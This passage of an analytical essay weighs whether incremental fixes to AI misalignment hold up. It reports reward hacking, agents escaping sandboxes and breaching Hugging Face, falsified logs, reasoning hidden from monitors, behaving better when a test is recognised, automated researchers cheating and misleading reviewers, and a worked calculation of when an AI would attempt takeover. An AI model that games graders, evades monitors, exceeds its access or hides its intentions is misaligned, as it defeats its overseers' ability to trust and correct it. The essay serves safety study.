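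The next repair was a monitor that reads the record of each run and reduces the reward when it recognises a suspicious pattern on its list. After each stretch of training, another model looks through new runs for cheats that aren't yet on the list, and the ones that keep turning up are added. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of all runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
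|---|---|---|
| Flagged for cheating | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Flagged, and passed the tests | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Not flagged, and passed the tests | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All runs that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse, even though the number of tasks the model passed without being flagged rose by half.

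The same monitor penalised the cheats in training and counted them afterwards, which weakens this result. If the agent learned a cheat that the monitor didn't recognise, it would appear in the table as honest work. A second monitor not used in training would give a more reliable count.

Broken tasks were common enough to need their own checker. Some of the team's tasks had instructions that referred to private Slack conversations, and some had tests that expected a typo in the output. There were far more broken tasks among those that no run had solved than among those that most runs solved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a similar precaution. The model's developers used model judges to decide whether an unsolved task was hard or broken, and gave zero reward to any passing solution that another judge identified as a cheat.

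### Two months inside OpenAI's test systems

On 8 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent got a spreadsheet task that required files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to break into an internal service that supplied software packages, one of the few tools it had. Over the next two months, other agents used that service to leave each other notes, reach the internet and eventually take administrator control. OpenAI describes these events in its August technical report.

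| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | One team noticed around this time, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
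| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Revoked the agents' access, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | Restarted its security tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data | |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Detected the activity, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

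The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents found another way onto the internet less than two days later. OpenAI had repaired the service but not the model. During the weeks when the loopholes were open, it had trained the agents behind most of the attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting systems outside their task. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that this kind of probing had increased as the run went on.

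OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the July events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

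### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This fits the simple account of s and q, in which an agent with no honest way to succeed has the most to gain from cheating.

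OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to understand the scoring. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read ExploitGym's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it.

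OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. OpenAI acknowledges that the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

This finding is a problem for attempts to stop cheating with stricter scoring. Checking how an agent got its answer is a sensible way to close a loophole, and Qwen's monitor does something similar. But here agents believed there was such a check, which led them to look for ways to deceive it. This is only one case, and agents in a better-sealed environment would have had fewer ways to act on that belief.

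Some of them also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The disagreement matters because a monitor is unreliable if the records it reads are false.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, which would bring the industry closer to how aviation handles incidents.

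### Stopping to redesign

After the attack, OpenAI did much more than patch the package service again. It removed the service from the research environment and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Meanwhile, the company was moving agents into more isolated environments with less network access. It also began to require monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For impossible tasks, it expanded its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising that the task is broken and either asking for clarification or stopping.

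OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one.

On 20 September, an agent in training again got past its network restrictions. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and later called for safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

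Most of this is still patching in the ordinary sense. Each change was a response to a known failure, and none required a conceptual breakthrough, since isolation and independent layers of defence are old ideas in computer security. So incrementalists can reasonably count a pause and a redesign as part of their method, as they would the grounding of an aircraft.

Safety cases fit incrementalism less easily, because a patch deals with a failure somebody has already found, whereas in a safety case for a new training run, developers must also explain why unseen failures are unlikely or would do little harm. If they can build convincing safety cases from what they learned in earlier repairs, incrementalism will have passed a hard test. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after fixing every route it knew to be dangerous, and its experience suggests how difficult this is.

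### Ordinary faults with known remedies

Incrementalists have a good reply to the claim that agents will always find another way. Hardening environments does reduce cheating, and it eliminated most of it in both Thaman's benchmark and Qwen's training. Many of OpenAI's faults were also ordinary ones that security engineers knew how to prevent long before there were language models. Many workloads shared one credential, agents without internet access could reach a service that had it, and responders let a test continue after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

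The reply doesn't cover the previously unknown flaws in the package service that the agents also exploited. Ross Anderson's problem applies here too, and it may be worse because hundreds of agents were searching at once and sharing what they found. Isolation is the better remedy for unknown flaws because it limits what an agent can reach through any of them. It would probably have stopped this attack if OpenAI had applied it strictly in May.

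But a developer can't keep agents isolated forever. People want them to work on the open internet, with real files and accounts, and nobody can close every loophole there. So an agent also has to learn not to exploit the loopholes that remain.

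## Training models not to cheat, and what the training hides

A developer who can't close every loophole can still penalize the cheating that a monitor detects, as the Qwen team did. But fewer flagged runs don't necessarily mean less cheating.

Suppose an agent cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 90% of those, so it flags 180. After training that penalises flagged runs, the monitor flags only 18 of 1,000. The agent may now cheat in only 20 runs, with the monitor still catching 90%, or it may still cheat in 180, with the monitor catching only 10%. To tell which has happened, researchers need a second measure that was not used in the training, such as hidden tests. They can also put the model in unfamiliar situations, or change what it believes about the grading, and see whether the good behaviour lasts.

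### Punishing the written plan

Reasoning models write notes before they act, and the notes often mention cheating. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that planned during training to make a checking function "always return true". Another language model can read the notes and flag such plans.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported what can happen when the monitor's judgment is part of the reward. According to Rogero, models learned to hide their reasoning but kept cheating.

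In the earlier example, honest work succeeds 30% of the time and cheating 80%. Suppose the reward drops to zero whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. An agent that writes down its plan to cheat then earns nothing. An honest agent earns 0.3 on average, and one that cheats without mentioning it earns 0.8, so training favours silent cheating. Honest work would earn more reward only if the monitor also caught more than 62.5% of the silent cheats.

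This is the clearest case of displacement among the repairs to cheating. It also leaves the developer worse informed, because the notes no longer reveal the cheating. It is safer to use the monitor to find and close loopholes, without rewarding the model for innocent-looking notes. OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the notes informative, because it has relied more heavily on monitoring them since the Hugging Face attack.

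A model's notes can be incomplete even when training doesn't penalize them. According to Rogero, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, so a monitor that reads only the notes could miss many of the rest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's notes mentioned one.

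### Cheating that spreads

Cheating in training can also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour worsens behaviour elsewhere.

That November, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking in a realistic training pipeline. Models that learned to cheat became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

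MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried the usual repair, safety training based on human ratings of answers to chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only chat would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

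After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could lead to similar behaviour. It trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments that it knew could be cheated, and called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulations based on recent incidents, Hacker-Opus broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, while the version from before this training never did.

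Yet Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, and Anthropic found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, so the effects were narrower in that respect than in the 2025 experiment. Anthropic intended Hacker-Opus to show what might happen without its usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating, so these results don't describe the Claude models it sells.

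How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to teach models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the cheating to other coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did.

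These results favour fixing the cause over fixing its effects one at a time. If cheating in training leads to deception and sabotage, closing a loophole early may prevent several failures at once, as incrementalists hope. But the safety training applied afterwards worked best in situations like those it covered.

### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is one repair meant to limit what a model learns from cheating that slips through during training. The developer changes the training instructions to permit or even request the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that permission out when people use the model.

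In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions that cheated, using prompts that asked for code that works only on the given test cases. A model that learns to produce such code without being asked may learn to disregard what users want, but if the prompt requests the cheat, the same solution is an example of following instructions. They found that requesting the cheat during training reduced cheating later without much loss of the abilities they wanted to teach. The prompts that most strongly provoked cheating before training worked best, so developers can use that test to choose among prompts.

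In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. This is good evidence for incrementalism, because a small change to the instructions prevented most of the misalignment even though training still rewarded cheating. But researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works, and Rogero notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one of several layers of defence.

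The unwanted behaviour may also still be there after training. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models rarely misbehaved with ordinary instructions, but telling them that they were evil brought the misbehaviour back fairly easily. Telling them "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree, apparently because it mentioned writing code.

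### Repairs that hold until the context changes

Dubiński and colleagues tested how well several repairs work when the context changes. They trained models on bad examples, applied a repair, and asked questions such as how to make money quickly, first without and then with some reminder of the bad examples. The first three rows below are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1.

| Repair | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
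|---|---|---|
| Mix poisonous fish recipes (20%) with harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions that mentioned the sea, seafood or fishing |
| Mix insecure code (20%) with good chat answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the model had to answer in a code template |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 good chat answers | Near 0% | 0.41% with the same template |
| Say that the insecure code is for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentioned a class |

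Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment. They argue that training on bad examples changes the model's general behaviour and also teaches it to behave differently in particular contexts. A repair can reverse the general change but leave much of the context-specific behaviour. The misbehaviour that returns also extends beyond the original subject. A model trained on poisonous recipes may give bad advice about money if the question mentions the sea.

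The third row is much more encouraging than the second. After the extra training, even the reminder produced a misaligned answer only about once in 240 attempts. So adding good examples afterwards can remove most of the hidden problem too, at least when the bad examples came from a small, separate round of training. But tests without the reminder would have missed almost all of what remained.

Inoculation gave the least predictable results. In one experiment, the bad examples taught GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of them almost never did so without that instruction, but nearly always did when it was restored. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also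 brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results varied a lot between training runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona when the inoculation was worded differently.

These experiments don't overturn Anthropic's 75–90% figure. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to copy examples, while Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues made their training more like Anthropic's, they found less hidden misalignment. After they trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's, its misalignment under the original inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

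However, Anthropic's figure comes from tests that left out the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't measure how much misalignment the prompt would bring back. A developer who knows what the bad examples were can test the model with reminders of them. Anyone else would have to guess which reminders to try, and would probably miss an unlikely one such as a question about fishing.

### Doing what the grader wants

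Training can also teach a model to behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behavior. Such a model is hard to identify because it acts exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume the others wanted it too.

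Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. Late in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

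The size of this effect can be expressed as a difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

Here R₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the model believes the grader rewards it, and R₂ is the rate when it believes the grader rewards the opposite. If the model's belief about the grader made no difference, Δ would be zero. For promise-breaking, Δ is about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late. Believing that the grader rewards breaking promises rather than keeping them therefore doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

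Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their preferences changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

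The experiment covers one training run, and OpenAI had given these versions of o3 no safety training, so it can't show how the released o3 would have behaved. The method also depends on the invented documents changing a model's beliefs without changing much else.

Still, it exposes a weakness in tests that reward good behaviour. When they believed the grader wanted honesty, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time and the early version 76%. A tester who saw only those runs would have called the late version more honest. Safety training might give such a model a real preference for honesty, or might only teach it where graders check for honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the second outcome will become more common, but they haven't tested this.

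Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Repairs made by automated researchers

The best evidence that fixes can work beyond the cases they were designed for comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to repair ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and reward hacking. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already reduced sycophancy and some jailbreaks with little human help.

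For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Each attempt took about half an hour of training. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

Three to five benchmarks measured progress on each failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

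closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method's result on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the baseline, which is the model's score before the repair, and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score lower than one that closed 40% on all three. This makes it harder to score well by moving a failure from one test to another. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

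Chen and colleagues then tested each repair on measures the agents hadn't been optimising for. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the unrepaired model for all ten failures. In Anthropic's Petri audit, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, so a developer could reuse a repair on a bigger model instead of inventing a new one.

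This is stronger evidence that fixes accumulate than most companies' reports on their own models, because Chen and colleagues withheld some tests from the agents. In one of their side experiments, the agents optimised for a single benchmark and the improvement didn't carry over to others, which shows why several tests are needed.

But mitigation can leave most of a measured failure in place. In two runs on sycophancy that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The paper's title also limits the claim to well-characterised failures, although the title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, drops that qualification. The qualification matters because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark for the failure.

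The agents made repairs much cheaper. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150. The agents' best method also beat the best human one on all seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, which could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans could not revise theirs. Even so, cheaper repairs matter if safety depends on continued spending.

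In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours fixing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet had to work on all ten failures together, and Chen and colleagues rejected any change that made one of them significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early Opus scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on that audit.

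Some of the automated researchers cheated too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

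The study also leaves open whether the repairs last. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested them after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made o3 more responsive to the grader. Researchers could do so by training the repaired models at length with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, leaving some loopholes open, and then repeating the unseen benchmarks, the audits and the experiment with invented documents. If the repairs accumulate, they should survive this training in agents' work as well as in chat. If training only displaces the failures, the failures should return first in tasks that resemble the coding tasks, while the models still pass the chat tests.

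## Whether the record says anything about more capable systems

Developers have made all these repairs to models whose work people can still follow. The dispute over incrementalism is mainly about later models, whose work people may not be able to follow and whose mistakes could do far more damage. Evidence from current models can test only some of the premises in each side's argument.

### Learning from each model in turn

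OpenAI wrote in its 2025 statement on safety that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, developers can learn little from weaker systems except by treating them with exaggerated caution, so the company at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each giving developers practice for the next.

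The argument for incrementalism assumes that failures will appear early, in models too weak to do irreparable damage, and that developers will notice and fix them quickly. It also assumes that the fixes, or the methods behind them, will work on the next model.

At current levels of ability, the evidence supports all three premises fairly well. Flattery and test-cheating appeared long before models could do much harm with them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days, but needed two months to understand what its agents were doing with the package service. The repairs that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found also worked on models several times as large. But these results can't show whether the premises will still hold when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. In its statement, OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive"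 for future ones.

OpenAI's experience with a long-running model in 2026 is a good example of the method. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying, and once spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment to publish a result. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

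Incrementalists are right that this failure appeared early, in limited use, and that OpenAI repaired it. Sceptics are also right that it came with a new ability, persistence, and that nothing in the good record of less persistent models had pointed to it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more on slow adoption than on current methods working on more capable systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough. Researchers can test part of this by measuring how fast organisations hand risky work to AI. But slow adoption wouldn't prevent every accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested inside OpenAI, and no customer had adopted them.

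Jan Leike's version has a narrower goal. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can still check the model's work because this research is their own field, and the model can then work on aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In January 2026 he reported that Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and read most of the team's transcripts.

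Chen and colleagues' study tests the first half of this plan, and the automated researchers did well on known failures. The study can't test whether people would notice an error that all such researchers made. A reader makes this point in a comment under Leike's essay. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a given flaw 20% of the time, all five miss it about once in 3,000 times, but five copies of one model might all miss it 20% of the time.

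According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's safety statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If nobody can test a premise in advance, whether a model is released depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

### A failure that nobody is left to repair

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares can accept that patches work on current models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the development of AI into a time before it could overpower humanity and a time after. Engineers can learn from failures in the first period, but a serious failure in the second would leave nobody able to fix it. They compare this to space probes, which engineers can test for years on Earth but can't reach after launch. The methods for making a powerful AI safe would therefore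 have to work on the first real attempt, in conditions nobody had been able to test.

An incrementalist will answer that if abilities grow gradually, the last safe model will closely resemble the first dangerous one. But behaviour can change suddenly even when ability doesn't. Suppose an AI would gain 10 points by seizing control and lose 90 if it tried and failed. If its chance of success is s, trying pays only when

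10s > 90(1 − s)

which means when s is above 90%. As its chances rose from 10% to 50% to 89%, it would behave perfectly. At 91% it would act, and its earlier good behaviour would have been no warning.

The example assumes an AI with a lasting goal, an accurate idea of its chances of success and the ability to hide its intentions throughout. Current models don't look much like that. In July, OpenAI's agents left each other thousands of messages, crashed a service and attacked an outside company for answers they already had. An AI that overestimated its chances would act too soon, and its failed attempt would serve as a warning if developers took it seriously.

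Evidence from deployed models can test whether they have begun anything like patient planning, in which a model behaves well until it is able to win. So far there is little sign of it. This evidence can't test what the first AI able to win would do, and a model that was waiting successfully would look well-behaved in the record.

MIRI's September 2026 report makes a more modest argument that is easier to check. Rogero concludes that nobody has a fix for reward hacking that stays reliable as AI abilities grow quickly. He describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating to coordinated cyberattacks, and writes that agents often escalate when developers close one route. The incidents are real, but they are a collection of striking cases. To measure how often agents escalate, a developer would also have to count the agents that gave up when a route was closed. Even a high rate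 wouldn't show that agents will eventually escalate beyond what any developer can contain.

Years without a catastrophe are also weaker evidence than they seem. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk may keep rising until a catastrophe happens, and that the lack of one so far is only modest evidence against this. If each new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 74% chance of 30 releases in a row without one. At 10%, the chance would be about 4%. These figures assume a constant risk. If newer models are more dangerous, the earlier releases are even weaker evidence about the next one.

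### What Vassilev's proof rules out

Another argument is that patching can never be finished, because attackers will always have something left to find. Apostol Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) seems to support this with a proof that no finite set of guardrails stops every prompt. The proof, which NIST publicised in June 2026, builds on Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

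The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is more than n bits long". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement when n is a million. Someone could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a prompt with such a proof, and outputs that prompt. The program would need about log₂ n bits to store n (20 for a million), plus perhaps a few thousand more for a fixed set of instructions. It would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would output a prompt that had been proven to require a program longer than that. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement.

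But a safety filter has to detect whether a prompt asks for something harmful, which doesn't require computing the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. The proof doesn't show that any particular harmful prompt escapes the filter. The claim that some jailbreak will always get through also can't be true of every possible filter, because one that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak.

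*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states a related limit without this problem. It considers a guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run. The guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both when danger depends on what a program does. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound but not complete, so developers face a trade-off between missed dangers and false positives. Anthropic made this trade-off when it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.

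Real systems accept prompts of limited length, so in principle a finite list could contain every forbidden one. Vassilev replies that the limits are too large for this to help. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts ten pieces long, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Developers can't test every prompt, but a classifier might still recognise harmful requests it has never seen, and this is how developers already try to stop them.

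Even if there is always some prompt that gets through, an attacker has to find it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Proving that such a prompt exists shows only that p is greater than zero. At 10 cents an attempt, a jailbreak costs an average of $100 if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and $1 million if one in ten million does.

Vassilev draws a similar conclusion. He recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make "the cost of finding new exploits" exceed what attackers can spend. An incrementalist could agree with all of this, though it describes a continuing arms race that the defender has the resources to keep winning.

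Tests of deployed models, such as FAR.AI's, can measure the cost to today's attackers, but not whether it will stay high once attackers have more capable models to search with. Cost is also a poor deterrent when the model itself is looking for a way round the safeguards. In the July attack, for example, OpenAI was paying for the computing power the agents used.

### Hubinger's middle position

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepts much of the incrementalist case for current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most of them "pretty well aligned". He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away failures they can easily detect, such as reward hacking. He borrows a scale from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, in which aligning AI might be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or settling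 P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far hasn't ruled out that alignment is as hard as Apollo.

His main reason is that developers can fix a model's behaviour only if someone can look at what it did and judge whether it was wrong. People can still do this, so developers haven't yet had to oversee something smarter than they are. They have met models that behave well for the wrong reasons, but these were easy to detect because the models wrote their plans in their notes and researchers could bring out the misbehaviour with invented scenarios.

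At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would become catastrophic. The table compares those estimates with his view in November 2025.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on its own | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
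| Long training on tasks that reward influence over the world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

The last of these might arise if a developer trained an AI to run a company for years. Such training would reward gathering money and influence, and could produce a model with long-term goals of its own. That model would have a reason to pretend to be aligned during training, so that nobody changed its goals. As long as the pretense worked, the reward would not push the model to change.

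The first row shows that evidence can count against a pessimistic theory, since Hubinger lowered his estimate after larger models turned out better than the theory had suggested. The events of 2026 begin to test the last row. OpenAI's agents took control of systems they weren't supposed to touch, but apparently to get test results rather than lasting power. Anthropic found no self-preservation in the model it had deliberately trained in environments that could be cheated. This counts slightly against the theory, but those tasks lasted hours or days, and the theory concerns goals pursued for much longer.

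The record can't show whether a training method will work when nobody can judge the outcome. Hubinger calls this "one-shotting" alignment. He suggests preparing for it with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign so that they know what the hidden problem is. If a method reliably finds and fixes that problem, developers have some reason to trust it where they can't check the result. This is about as close as anyone can come to rehearsing the first real attempt, although a fault that researchers plant may be easier to remove than one that develops by itself.

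Hubinger also supports Leike's plan to automate alignment research, but thinks people should still work on the hard parts now, because the automated researcher has to be aligned too and might not have time to finish in a race between companies.

### Models that recognise a test

The record could also become less informative about current models. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a falling rate of misbehaviour may mean that the model has improved or that it has become better at spotting tests.

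peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a newer Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. With a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

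Suppose a model cheats on 7% of the tests it recognises as tests and 34% of those it doesn't. If it recognised 20% of the tests, its measured cheating rate would be 28.6%. If the next version cheated at the same two rates but recognised 80% of the tests, the measured rate would be 12.4%. The measured rate would have fallen by more than half, with no change in how often the model cheated when it thought the work was real.

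Something like this may already have happened. On peralice's unfinished benchmark of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in avoiding the planted traps.

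Models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

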